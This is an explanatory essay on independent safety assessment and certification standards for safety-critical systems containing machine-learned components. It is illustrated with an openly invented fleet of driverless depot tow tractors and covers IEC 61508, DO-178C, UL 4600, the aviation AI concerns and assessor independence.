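# Independent Safety Assessment of AI-Based Safety-Critical Systems and the Making of Safety Standards

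## Independent safety assessment, safety cases and learned components

In an independent safety assessment, someone outside a project judges whether a safety-critical system, meaning one that could kill or injure people, is safe enough for its intended use. Examples of such systems include train brakes, reactor shutdown systems, flight controls and radiation therapy machines. The person or team making the judgment is called an independent safety assessor, or ISA. Some industries require one. *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), a guide from the ISA Working Group, a British panel of practitioners, gives safety-critical work on the UK railway as an example.

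Assessors work largely from published standards, which committees of engineers draft and vote on. Most of those standards date from a time when people designed every part of a system, including all of its code. Newer systems often contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of programming. Assessors cannot check such a part the way they would check a program, and much current work on assessments and standards concerns what to do instead.

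### The tow tractors

The discussion below uses a single example, which is invented, as are its numbers. A depot runs 50 driverless tow tractors, which pull carts across a floor where people also walk. Each tractor meets a person in its path 40 times a day and works 250 days a year, so the fleet has 50 × 40 × 250 = 500,000 encounters a year. A camera on each tractor feeds a learned detector, which triggers the brakes when it detects a person. The second safeguard is a conventional laser scanner, which measures the distance to whatever is ahead and triggers the brakes if that distance gets too short.

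Because this depot has so many encounters a year, a detector that missed a person in one encounter out of a thousand would still leave 500 encounters a year to the scanner.

### Hazard, risk and "safe enough"

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Water on a staircase is the first example in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide written by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), for its own staff. At the depot, a moving tractor with a person in front of it is a hazard. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, and neither means much alone. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by a committee of American experts, points out that combining them lets engineers put a rare reactor meltdown and a common car crash on the same scale.

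No activity is free of risk, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable. The National Academies define tolerable risk as the level society accepts in a given context, and they consider a system safe once its risk falls below that level. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft can differ between airline and military service.

British law requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Unlike in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an employer may therefore have to adopt a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. To illustrate the extremes, HSE say that spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be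 grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the standard that British defence contractors work to, requires them to reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost.

Most real choices, such as whether to fit a second scanner to every tractor, fall well between those extremes and need judgement. The Ministry of Defence leaves that judgement to an "accountable person" with the authority to take safety decisions for the activity, rather than to the assessor.

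Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It includes the tractor's automatic braking but not a painted walkway, which has no such system. The main international standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Committees have derived separate standards from it for process plants, machinery, road vehicles and other sectors. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting closed on 13 November 2026 on the first part of a third edition, whose scope now includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, according to *IEC 61508-1 ED3* in the standards catalogue Genorma.

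Functional safety traditionally concentrates on faults, but a learned detector can cause harm without one. For example, it can miss somebody crouching behind a cart even when the camera and processor work and the software runs exactly as it did in testing. A separate standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, covers this kind of problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

An integrity level is a grade of required rigour or risk reduction. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* explains that IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 for protection against the highest risks. A higher level typically requires more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls SIL 4, though aviation has its own scale, the design assurance level (DAL),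 and carmakers use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). An integrity level applies to a safety function, so at the depot it would apply to "stop for a person", not to the tractor as a whole.

All these judgements hold only within the system's operating domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. For the tractors, that would include the floor surface, the lighting, the top speed and the kinds of people and objects found in the aisles. If the depot sends a tractor into a dark, wet yard, an opinion about its safety indoors does not apply there.

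A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The Ministry of Defence want the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". "Assurance case" is the wider term for such an argument about any property of a system. Test reports alone are not a safety case, because somebody still has to explain why, taken together, they support the claim that the tractors will not run people over. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram.

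### What the assessor judges, and who else checks

The ISA Working Group defines independent safety assessment as judging whether a system's safety requirements are "appropriate and adequate for the planned application" and whether the system satisfies them. Assessors must form this judgement separately from anyone who designs, develops or operates the system.

The first question is easy to overlook. Suppose the tractor's specification requires it to stop for any person standing upright, and tests show that it always does. The answer to the second question is then yes, but the answer to the first is no, because people in depots also kneel to pick things up. An assessor who looked only at the test results would approve the tractor even though it is dangerous.

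An assessor is also different from a safety adviser. The assessor's job is to point out gaps, and an assessor who proposes a remedy acquires an interest in that remedy succeeding. The ISA Working Group therefore recommend that developers who want detailed advice on filling a gap get it from somebody else.

Several other people and organisations check safety, and newcomers often confuse them with the ISA. The developer's own verifier is the closest to the work. Verification checks whether the team built the system correctly, and validation checks whether it built the right system. The National Academies recommend that the people who do this work form a separate team from those who write the requirements and build the product. For a learned component, they also want that team to specify and collect its own data. Even when separate, the team still works for the developer. In British defence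 contracts, the contractor's safety auditor checks that the contractor has carried out its safety management plan, while the ISA, whom the ministry appoints, can also question whether the plan was suitable.

According to *Conformity assessment* by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a certification body provides written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specified requirements. ISO publishes standards but does not issue certificates itself.

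A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to check products before they go on sale, when EU product law requires a third party to do so. The manufacturer chooses which notified body to use, and the European Commission's *Notified bodies* describes the work as "a service to manufacturers in an area of public interest". The manufacturer is still responsible for the product's compliance, as STRMTG, the French transport safety authority, notes in *What is a notified body?*. The equivalent in Great Britain is called an approved body.

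Regulators are public authorities with legal powers. In Britain, HSE inspectors decide whether employers have complied with the law. In the United States, separate agencies regulate workplaces, road vehicles and medical devices. According to the National Academies, the Federal Aviation Administration generally gets involved early in the development of an aircraft's safety systems, while the road-safety regulator more often gets involved near the end of development.

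| Role | Who normally pays | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's verifier | The developer | Whether the product meets the developer's own specification |
| Independent safety assessor | Whoever appoints the assessor: customer, operator or developer | What opinion to give on both questions; the accountable person decides whether to accept the risk |
| Certification body | The organisation that wants the certificate | Whether to issue the certificate |
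| Notified body | The manufacturer | Whether the product passes the third-party check that EU law requires |
| Regulator | The state, often with fees from the firms it oversees | Whether a firm has complied with the law, and what enforcement follows |

In three of the five rows, the party whose work is being examined always pays for the examination, and it often pays for an ISA too. This arrangement explains why standards place so much emphasis on the assessor's independence, though it does not make the verdict worthless. As the customer, the Ministry of Defence avoids the problem by appointing the ISA itself.

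### How developers make a learned component

The depot's detector is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, the developer collects images of depot floors, and people draw a box around every person in every image. These boxes are the labels. The untrained network gives useless answers. A formula called the loss function measures how far its answers are from the labels, averaged over all $N$ training images:

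$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for any mismatch, such as a missed person or a box in the wrong place. A training algorithm works out which small changes to the parameters would lower $L$, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. Developers track progress on validation images, then measure the result on test images kept out of training. After that they normally freeze the parameters. A system that kept learning in service would need evidence that every change it might make to itself was safe. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes producing such evidence as infeasible in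 most cases.

In the laser scanner, a particular comparison in the program implements the requirement to brake when an object comes too close, and particular tests check that comparison. An assessor can trace the requirement through the code to the tests, or trace the tests back to the requirement. If the scanner brakes too late, an engineer can find the line of code responsible and correct it.

The detector breaks this chain in more than one place. First, nobody can write a complete rule for which patterns of pixels show a person. Adelard observe that if somebody could, the developer could probably program the rule without machine learning. The written requirement therefore remains as general as "detect people", and the training images supply the rest. Adelard and the National Academies both conclude that the training data are in effect the component's specification. This specification is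 always incomplete, because no data set covers every possible scene.

It can also specify the wrong thing. Suppose every worker in the depot's training images wore a high-visibility vest. A network that detected vests would score as well in training as one that detected people, but it would fail to detect a visitor in a dark coat. The National Academies mention a similar real case, in which a system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background.

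Reading the finished network does not expose such a mistake, because its behaviour comes from all the parameters acting together and no single parameter corresponds to "person" or "vest". Researchers are working on ways to extract explanations, but the National Academies judge it impossible to find errors and gaps in coverage by inspecting the internals of a large network. To repair the network, the developer can add pictures of people in dark coats and retrain it, but retraining changes its behaviour on every input, including those it used to get right, so Adelard expect all the testing to start again.

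Traceability is lost only between the requirement to "detect people" and the network's parameters. Engineers can still trace the tractor's overall requirement to stop for people down to the brakes and the scanner. The code that runs the network is ordinary software, and they can analyse it with ordinary tools. The Ministry of Defence accepts that traceability may be lost with machine learning, and asks contractors for an alternative argument that the system meets the requirement.

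Much of that argument will be statistical. The detector's errors are systematic, since a frozen network makes the same mistake whenever it is given the same image. But nobody can list the images that cause mistakes, so Adelard find it more practical to treat the failures as if they were random. They doubt that, in many cases, any amount of testing will bring confidence up to the level that conventional software can reach. The National Academies contrast the 5 percent error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems built to IEC 61508 can have. The comparison is loose, because the first rate is per image while the second would normally be per hour of operation, and because sorting photographs into categories is a different task from spotting people in an aisle. Still, the gap is many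 orders of magnitude, which is a good reason for the depot to have a scanner as well as a camera.

### The order of an assessment

The ISA Working Group lists the assessor's key tasks as understanding the scope and context, planning a strategy, gathering evidence, forming a judgement and managing the outcomes. At the depot, the work starts a little earlier, when the operator or the tractors' manufacturer appoints an assessor with the right competence and enough independence. The assessor then plans the assessment, agreeing its scope and depth with the client.

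The assessor then turns to the safety case and reads the argument before most of the evidence, because the argument shows which evidence matters. If the case relies heavily on the scanner detecting whatever the camera misses, the assessor will want to know whether the same conditions could make both fail. Next, the assessor examines the evidence: the requirements, the training data, the test results and the safeguards that operate while the tractors run. This usually involves auditing, reading project documents and doing new analysis, and sometimes watching tests in person.

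The assessor reports an opinion and any gaps, and the accountable person decides whether the tractors may run. The opinion covers one version of the detector in one operating domain. When the manufacturer retrains the detector, or the depot changes its lighting or opens a new aisle, the assessor has to work out which parts of the opinion still apply and reassess the rest.

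## How an independent assessment differs from certification against a standard

If the tow tractors' manufacturer already holds an IEC 61508 certificate for the braking software, the depot might wonder why it should also pay for an assessor. The certifier checks whether the software meets the standard's requirements. The assessor has to decide whether those requirements, together with the ones the manufacturer wrote for the product, are enough to protect people on this depot's floor.

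A certifier examines the product and the records that each clause of the standard calls for. An assessor can examine anything that bears on safety, including the depot's lighting and the instructions to its staff. The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) excludes compliance inspections from its scope, though it accepts that they may contribute evidence. Under the code, assessors should balance direct evidence, such as tests and analysis of the product, with indirect evidence, such as signs that the developer followed a sound process. They may also need to investigate in more depth where the technology is new.

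A certificate normally confirms that a type of product meets the standard, and it applies wherever customers use the product within the stated conditions. An independent assessor's opinion is narrower and can include reasons and reservations, for example that the tractors are safe enough if they keep to walking pace near the loading doors.

A certification body is responsible for its statement that a product meets the standard, while the manufacturer remains responsible for the product itself. If the certifier's engineers notice a danger that no clause of the standard covers, they may have no grounds to refuse the certificate. An independent assessor has to pursue such a danger. The code obliges assessors to make "best endeavours" to inform whoever is responsible for safe operation, even if the client rejects their judgement.

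Lucas Sanchez, who runs a branch of the rail assessment body CERTIFER, said in an interview for Critical Software's *Industry Voices* that recurring safety problems often come from misunderstandings between the groups involved. For example, operators may change a procedure without realising that the code depends on it. CERTIFER sells assessments, so Sanchez has an interest in making this point, but such a misunderstanding could plausibly happen at the depot, where the manufacturer might assume that nobody leaves carts in the aisles and the night shift might start parking them there.

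### How conventional software certification works

American and European regulators both accept DO-178C, the aviation software standard, as a way to show that airborne software complies with their rules. DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, such as tracing every piece of source code to a requirement. Developers can choose their methods but must produce evidence for each objective. Software at design assurance level D, whose failure would have minor effects, has 26 objectives. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71, and for many of them someone other than the author must do the checking.

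A reviewer can trace the requirements to the code to find any that nobody implemented, and trace the code back to the requirements to find code that serves none of them.

Structural coverage is a check on the tests. Testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. Take a program that brakes if the scanner reports a close object or the camera's detector reports a person:

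- At level C every statement has to run, so for this line a single test with a close object could be enough.
- At level B the decision must also come out both ways, which adds a test with a clear aisle. These two tests would pass even if a programmer had forgotten to connect the detector.
- At level A testers must show that each condition changes the outcome on its own, so they need another test in which only the detector reports a person. That test would expose the missing connection.

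If some code still has not run after all the requirements-based tests, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

IEC 61508 puts more weight than DO-178C on how developers work. Its software part contains tables of techniques, with a recommendation for each integrity level, and a developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique has to justify the omission and get an assessor's agreement. IEC 61508 also starts earlier, with a hazard analysis, whereas DO-178C takes its safety requirements from system engineers working to a separate standard. It also requires a functional safety assessment by someone with a degree of independence. Certification under IEC 61508 therefore already involves some of the judgement that an ISA would exercise.

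Both standards rely heavily on evidence about process, because testing alone can rarely demonstrate the very low failure rates that critical software needs. But a careful team can still write dangerous software. In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) describe a "large inductive gap" between assurance about the process and the integrity of the software. They propose to narrow it with an explicit argument about the product itself.

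### The "4+1" principles and learned components

*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, identifies four principles common to the software standards of aviation, rail, road vehicles and general industry, and a fifth that applies to the other four, hence "4+1". The principles are a convenient way to see which parts of conventional certification still work for the depot's detector.

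Principle 1 is that software safety requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards. Some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, registered one keystroke as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could get 100. Hawkins and colleagues want requirements to describe such failures concretely, since a general demand for correct software can miss the failures that matter. This is easy enough for the pump, which must register each key press only once. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a set of slides from the leaders of a European aviation committee on AI, gives pedestrian detection as an example of a task that is difficult to specify. The tractor's developer can require the detector not to miss anyone within eight metres, but listing the ways a network might miss someone is much harder, because nobody knows beforehand whether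 a dark coat or a raised arm will affect detection.

Principle 2 is that engineers must preserve the intent of a requirement as they break it down into detail. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed in heavy rain at Warsaw and ran off the runway, and two of the 70 people on board died. The original requirement was sound: the thrust reversers and the spoilers, wing panels that help slow an aircraft, must not deploy in the air. Engineers had turned it into a rule that these could deploy only if both main landing gears carried more than 12 tons or, for the spoilers only, if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down tilted onto one side, and its wheel skidded on the water without spinning fast enough. Neither condition held, so the system kept the spoilers and reversers shut, as specified.

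A reviewer could have read the rule about 12 tons and asked what would happen in a landing on one wheel. If the depot's detector has learned that a high-visibility vest means a person, no document contains that rule. The intent can get lost when the developer chooses the images and again when the network learns from them. The images also cannot serve as the only specification, because without something to compare them with, nobody could say that they were the wrong images.

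Principle 3, that the software must satisfy its requirements, applies to a learned component as much as to any other, but it is hard to know when testing has gone far enough. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its software shut the descent engines down too early, and inadequate testing for false touchdown signals contributed. With conventional code, structural coverage is one safeguard against inadequate testing. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that it does not help with a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can therefore give 100 percent coverage. One photograph of an empty aisle would give full coverage without testing whether the detector can see people.

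Principle 4 concerns hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not anticipate. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur produced false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had ignored that sensor and used a backup. But restarting the unit erased the record of the fault, so when the backup also failed, the software went back to the broken sensor. An engineer could have found this problem by working through what the design does at a restart. A trained network has no comparable design to work through. Engineers can test it with glare, odd postures or damaged images, but they have no way of knowing which hazardous conditions their tests have missed.

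The last principle, 4+1, is that confidence should be proportional to the software's contribution to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection. The two can fail independently, so engineers could accept lower integrity from the computer. The same reasoning applies well to the tractor's camera and scanner. It is harder to apply when a learned component has to carry much of the risk itself, because the principle depends on developers knowing how to obtain more confidence by doing more work. In aviation, there is not yet agreement on what that work would be. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept no learned components at levels A and B, the two most demanding, and the industry's own planned standard stops at level C.

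Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse the causes of uncertainty behind gaps of this kind. They identify extensions to conventional assurance that, taken together, "may go some way" to reducing the gaps, but an assessor would still have much to judge.

### The aviation committees' statement of concerns

Aviation engineers reviewed their own standards to establish how and why they "cannot be reliably used" for AI. The European standards body EUROCAE set up a working group on AI in June 2019, joined with a committee of the American body SAE International. By early 2021 the joint group had more than 500 members, including staff from aircraft makers and regulators. It published its findings that spring, as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), or AIR6988, and as EUROCAE's *Artificial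 Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), or ER-022. Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported the conclusion that existing standards are inadequate for safety-critical uses of AI and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance.

Bezzecchi and colleagues group the concerns under six headings. The first is general: the existing standards for systems, software and hardware make no provision for specifications that consist of data, or for the uncertainty that comes with them. Two more overlap with the failures of Principles 2 and 4, namely the loss of traceable requirements and the difficulty of predicting unintended behaviour. The remaining three are these:

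- **Training data.** Gaps in the data can lead to unintended behaviour, so the developer has to show that the data are complete, correct and representative.
- **Explainability.** Designers and users may be unable to interpret or justify what the system does.
- **Integration with conventional systems.** A learned component's performance is a matter of probabilities, while the systems around it are deterministic.

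The tractor must either brake or not, but a detector typically produces a score, such as 0.62 for "person", so somebody has to choose the score at which the tractor stops. If this threshold is too high, the tractor will hit people, and if it is too low, the tractor will keep stopping for shadows until the staff look for a way to switch the detector off. Someone reviewing the code would find nothing wrong with either setting.

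The statement of concerns listed problems for a new standard to solve. Writing that standard has taken longer than the group hoped. Gabreau and colleagues' roadmap scheduled the first issue for 2022, but the draft, ED-324, only went out for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025).

### UL 4600, a middle form

Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), known as UL 4600, is meant to keep the discipline of certification without prescribing an overall design process for autonomous vehicles. It contains criteria for judging a safety case. Developers must produce certain items, such as a log of hazards, but can find the hazards by any reasonable method. They work through long lists of prompts to avoid missing a topic. Underwriters Laboratories wrote the prompts for cars and light vans and expects many of them to apply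 to other ground vehicles. Some would be useful for the tow tractors and others irrelevant, and there may be none for hazards peculiar to a depot, such as people climbing on carts.

The unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, describes how the assessment works. The developer needs an independent assessor, who can be an employee. This assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether its parts trace to one another. Experts on the development team carry out the "substantive technical assessment" as a self-assessment. The final report states how far the developer has conformed to the standard but does not disclose the safety case.

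Dividing the work this way makes sense because the people who trained the detector know more about it than any outsider will learn in a few weeks, and because two auditors checking for completeness should reach similar results. But the people best able to doubt the detector also have a delivery date to meet. Under the ISA Working Group's code, the independent assessor also makes the technical judgement. Like UL 4600, the code allows the assessor to come from a separate department of the same company, so the important difference is in what the independent person has to judge. An auditor who checks that every claim has evidence attached may never need to decide whether the evidence is any good.

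### Fixed objectives or case-by-case judgement

One argument for fixed objectives is fairness, since manufacturers with similar products face the same demands and can estimate the cost before they start. An assessor under commercial pressure also has less room to give way, because the client cannot dispute that a required test is missing. Fixed objectives also help authorities accept each other's results. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that aviation authorities have traditionally based mutual recognition on jointly written standards, and warn that without such a standard for machine learning, manufacturers may have to go through certification twice.

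A standard's list of objectives relies on assumptions about the technology that may not hold when the technology changes. For example, a developer could fully meet the structural coverage objective for a neural network and learn almost nothing from doing so. An assessor who judges the safety case on its merits can drop that measure and ask for something more useful. But the outcome then depends on who the assessor is. A weak assessor may accept a poor argument that a checklist would have caught, and a client who dislikes one assessor's opinion may be able to find another assessor.

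In practice regulators mix the two. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses "issue papers" to settle novel questions within the ordinary certification process, one project at a time. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used this route for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process, along with test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules, with no reduction in the usual rigour. The example shows that the route works, but it is an easy case. The function is at level D and the pilot can ignore its advice, whereas on the tractor only the scanner, and no person, can check the detector's output before it reaches the brakes.

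The FAA is also concerned that the draft aviation standard emphasises development processes over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to define requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them. Habli and colleagues made much the same complaint about conventional software. It has more force for neural networks because there is less experience to show that a good training process produces a safe network.

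IEC 61508 also leaves room for a mixture. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) identifies clauses under which a developer might argue for a learned component. The developer could add a conventional monitor and claim safety only for the system as a whole, have the development process assessed, or rely on a record of safe use. The monitor is the most convincing option for the tractors, because a new detector has no record and it is still an open question how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications, as Ladkin observes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024).

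Fixed objectives are the better choice for ordinary code because engineers know from long use which mistakes those objectives catch. For learned components, a fixed list would for now be partly guesswork, so case-by-case judgement seems more honest until there are enough cases to base objectives on. The FAA has chosen roughly this path.

### The three models at the depot

Suppose the tractor project contains five flaws. The table gives the likely result if the depot relied on only one kind of examination.

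| Flaw | Certification of the braking software to IEC 61508 | UL 4600 assessment | Independent safety assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test has run the code that handles a lost camera signal | Very likely caught, by measuring coverage | Caught if the safety case lacks evidence for this code | Could be missed, since assessors usually sample |
| The requirement covers only people standing upright | Missed if the hazard analysis has the same gap | Caught if a prompt brings it up | Should be caught, as a question of adequate requirements |
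| Everyone in the training and test images wears a vest | Missed, because the code is correct | Missed by the audit; the developer's self-assessment might catch it | Caught if somebody competent looks through the images |
| The safety case has no evidence for braking on a wet floor | Probably missed if the certificate covers only software | Very likely caught, as a claim without support | Likely caught |
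| The night shift turns off half the lights | Missed, because it is a fact about the depot | Caught only if the safety case deals with lighting | Caught if the assessor visits at night or asks the staff |

Suppose the detector misses one person in a thousand in the test images. Over the year's 500,000 encounters, that rate would leave the scanner to deal with the 500 people mentioned earlier. But if one encounter in a hundred involves somebody without a vest, and the detector misses a fifth of these people, it misses 1,000 people in those 5,000 encounters and about 495 in the rest. The scanner then has to deal with about three times as many people as the test report implies. This could happen even with perfect braking code and a complete safety case, in which a test report supports the claim about detection. To find the problem, someone has to look at the test images and check whether the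 people in them are wearing vests.

An independent assessor might not open that folder either. The ISA Working Group's code doesn't oblige an assessor to look at any particular thing, and an assessor who had spent a career on relays and brake valves might read the test report, find the miss rate acceptable and move on. So it makes sense for the depot to use certification and audit first. The assessor could accept the certificates for the scanner and the braking code, after checking that the certified conditions match those on the depot's floor, and leave the search for unsupported claims to an audit. That would free most of the assessor's time for the detector, where neither a certificate nor an audit is much help.

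## Appointing the assessor and planning the assessment

Whether the depot's assessor ever opens the folder of test images depends a good deal on decisions made before the assessment. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015) treats hiring an assessor as a safety responsibility in its own right. A client who picks the wrong person, or signs a contract that doesn't allow a proper assessment, can make the system less safe.

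Abbott Risk Consulting's *international Engineering Safety Management Good Practice Handbook Volume 2* (2022), a guide for railway projects, recommends appointing the assessor before the end of the concept and feasibility stage. The depot is buying a finished tractor, so its equivalent deadline is the signing of the purchase contract. After signing, the depot can do little to make the manufacturer hand over training images.

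### Terms of reference

The assessor's remit sets out the scope and purpose of the assessment, the laws and standards that apply, and any earlier assessments whose results the assessor may take as given. Abbott Risk Consulting want both the project manager and the assessor to sign the remit. At the depot, the scope might cover version 4 of the detector on all 50 tractors, on the indoor floor, by day and by night.

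The remit should also list what it excludes. Suppose the depot leaves out the loading doors because its landlord controls the lighting there. Low sun through an open door could easily blind a camera, and a reader of the final opinion might not realise that nobody had considered it. The exclusion is reasonable only if the tractors stay away from the doors or somebody else assesses how they operate there.

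### Levels of independence

Assessors should declare and justify their independence in writing, for instance in the assessment plan. Under the ISA Working Group's code of practice, the independence requirements cover the whole team, including subcontractors, and the assessor must also consider their employer's activities. If the employer supplied part of the detector, the assessor has a conflict of interest even if they did not work on it. An assessor who discovers a conflict later must tell the client in writing and try to resolve it.

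How separate the assessor has to be usually depends on the standard. IEC 61508 sets minimum levels in two tables. One goes by the worst consequence and applies to stages such as hazard analysis, installation and operation. The other goes by SIL and applies to the design and construction of the system, including its software. Both follow the same pattern:

| Worst consequence | SIL (design and software) | Minimum independence |
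|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | SIL 1 | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | SIL 2 | Independent person or department |
| Several deaths | SIL 3 | Independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | SIL 4 | Independent organisation |

Where there is a choice, the higher level of independence applies if the developers have little experience of similar designs, or if the design or technology is especially complex or new. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment but may belong to the same department. An independent organisation has separate management and resources, though a large company may be able to meet that condition with a unit of its own.

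A tow tractor could kill one person, and its detector is new technology, so IEC 61508 would require the assessment to be done by at least an independent department. The manufacturer could meet that requirement with its own staff, so the depot exceeds the minimum by hiring an outside assessor.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades the independence of reviews and assessments from I0 to I3:

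- **I0:** somebody should do the check, and if they do, it must be someone other than the author of the work.
- **I1:** somebody other than the author must do the check.
- **I2:** the checker must come from outside the team and report to a different direct superior.
- **I3:** the checker must be independent of the department that did the work, in management, resources and authority to release the product.

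For the functional safety assessment, ISO 26262 sets I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D, the most demanding level. A carmaker can therefore assess even its most critical systems in-house. Abbott Risk Consulting are stricter about railways. At SIL 3 and 4, they recommend an assessor from another organisation, under contract to the system's buyer rather than its supplier. At lower levels, they accept an in-house assessor who reports to neither the project manager nor that manager's immediate boss.

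All these scales measure organisational separation, which is easy to check but leaves out a lot that affects an assessor's independence. An outside firm that gets half its income from the manufacturer may be less free to object than a stubborn employee of the manufacturer.

### Proof of competence

Nobody regulates independent safety assessors in Britain, according to the written answers that followed the ISA Working Group's 2020 webinar, *Is independence an overrated virtue?* Some industries, such as rail and aviation, run their own registration or competence schemes, and larger firms almost always have an internal scheme. Elsewhere the client has to judge assessors by their training, records and past work. Abbott Risk Consulting expect professional status in a relevant discipline and at least five years' experience as an assessor or safety engineer in a relevant area.

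One person will rarely know enough to assess a complex system, so the code of practice allows for a team with a single assessor in overall charge. The depot's team would need to know functional safety and industrial trucks. It would also need someone who has trained and tested image detectors and so knows where mistakes tend to occur. This specialist would ask, for example, whether near-identical frames from one video had ended up in both the training and test images, which makes a detector look better than it is. They should also be able to run the network, recompute its miss rate from the raw outputs, and break the result down by clothing, posture and lighting. Somebody also has to understand statistics well enough to judge how strong a conclusion a given number of test images supports.

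The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) requires the plan to explain how the assessor will fill any gaps in competence, for instance with specialist technical assessors. The plan should also cover foreseeable gaps, such as a team member's retirement. A machine-learning specialist may know nothing about safety. If the specialist reports that the detector misses a fifth of the people without vests, the lead assessor still has to judge the risk to someone walking across the floor. A short course in machine learning would help the lead follow the specialist's reasoning, but I would not expect it to replace the specialist.

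Whoever judges the assessor's competence should also be competent, which is difficult for a depot that has never bought machine learning. The depot could ask candidates to criticise an old test report and have an outside specialist read their answers.

### Access, payment and escalation

The contract should give the assessor timely access to everything the assessment needs, including the results of the developer's own verification. For the scanner and the braking code, this is mostly documents. For the detector, it also includes the training, validation and test images with their labels, and the frozen network in a form that the assessor can run. The assessor needs the images and the network to check the results in the test report.

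If the manufacturer bought the network from another company, the depot also has to secure access from that company. The ISA Working Group advise settling access rights during procurement and telling prospective assessors about any restrictions then. A restriction does not necessarily prevent an assessment. If the images cannot leave the manufacturer's premises, for example, the assessor can work there, provided the contract allows for the time.

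Payment must not depend on whether the client accepts the assessor's conclusions. The depot could pay in stages, with each payment due when the assessor delivers a report, whatever the findings. A tight fixed price can also put pressure on assessors, because they would have to investigate anything odd they found in the last week at their own expense. A reserve of extra paid days that the assessor can use without asking the project manager removes most of that pressure.

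The contract should also name who the assessor can go to if the project team will not resolve a concern, and rule out any penalty for doing so. At the depot, that would be the operations director, who is the accountable person and can keep the tractors parked.

### The ten requirements and the limits of advice

The ISA Working Group recommend that the contract bind the assessor to the group's code of practice, which has ten requirements:

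| Requirement | What the assessor has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Professional conduct | Behave as a relevant professional body would expect, whether or not they are a member |
| 2. Independence | Avoid anything that might affect their impartiality or call it into question |
| 3. Competence | Be demonstrably able to do the work, judge safety and explain the results |
| 4. Communication | Report clearly, promptly and in writing, and keep facts apart from opinions |
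| 5. Proportionality | Match the rigour of the assessment to the safety risk |
| 6. Advice | Give advice only if it clearly cannot compromise their independence |
| 7. Integrity | Resist pressure over time or money, including from their own employer |
| 8. Priority of safety | Press for safety to get due priority, and pass on any danger they notice outside their remit |
| 9. Escalation | Do their best to make the safety implications known to whoever is responsible for safety |
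| 10. Management and planning | Deliver results when the project needs them, without cutting the assessment short |

Requirement 6 probably causes the most trouble day to day, because project teams naturally ask the assessor what to do. The ISA Working Group allow general advice that would suit any broadly similar project, such as advice on good practice in safety management, the interpretation of standards and the consequences of choosing a particular technology. Assessors should not tell the team which design option to take, what technology to use or how to deal with a specific hazard.

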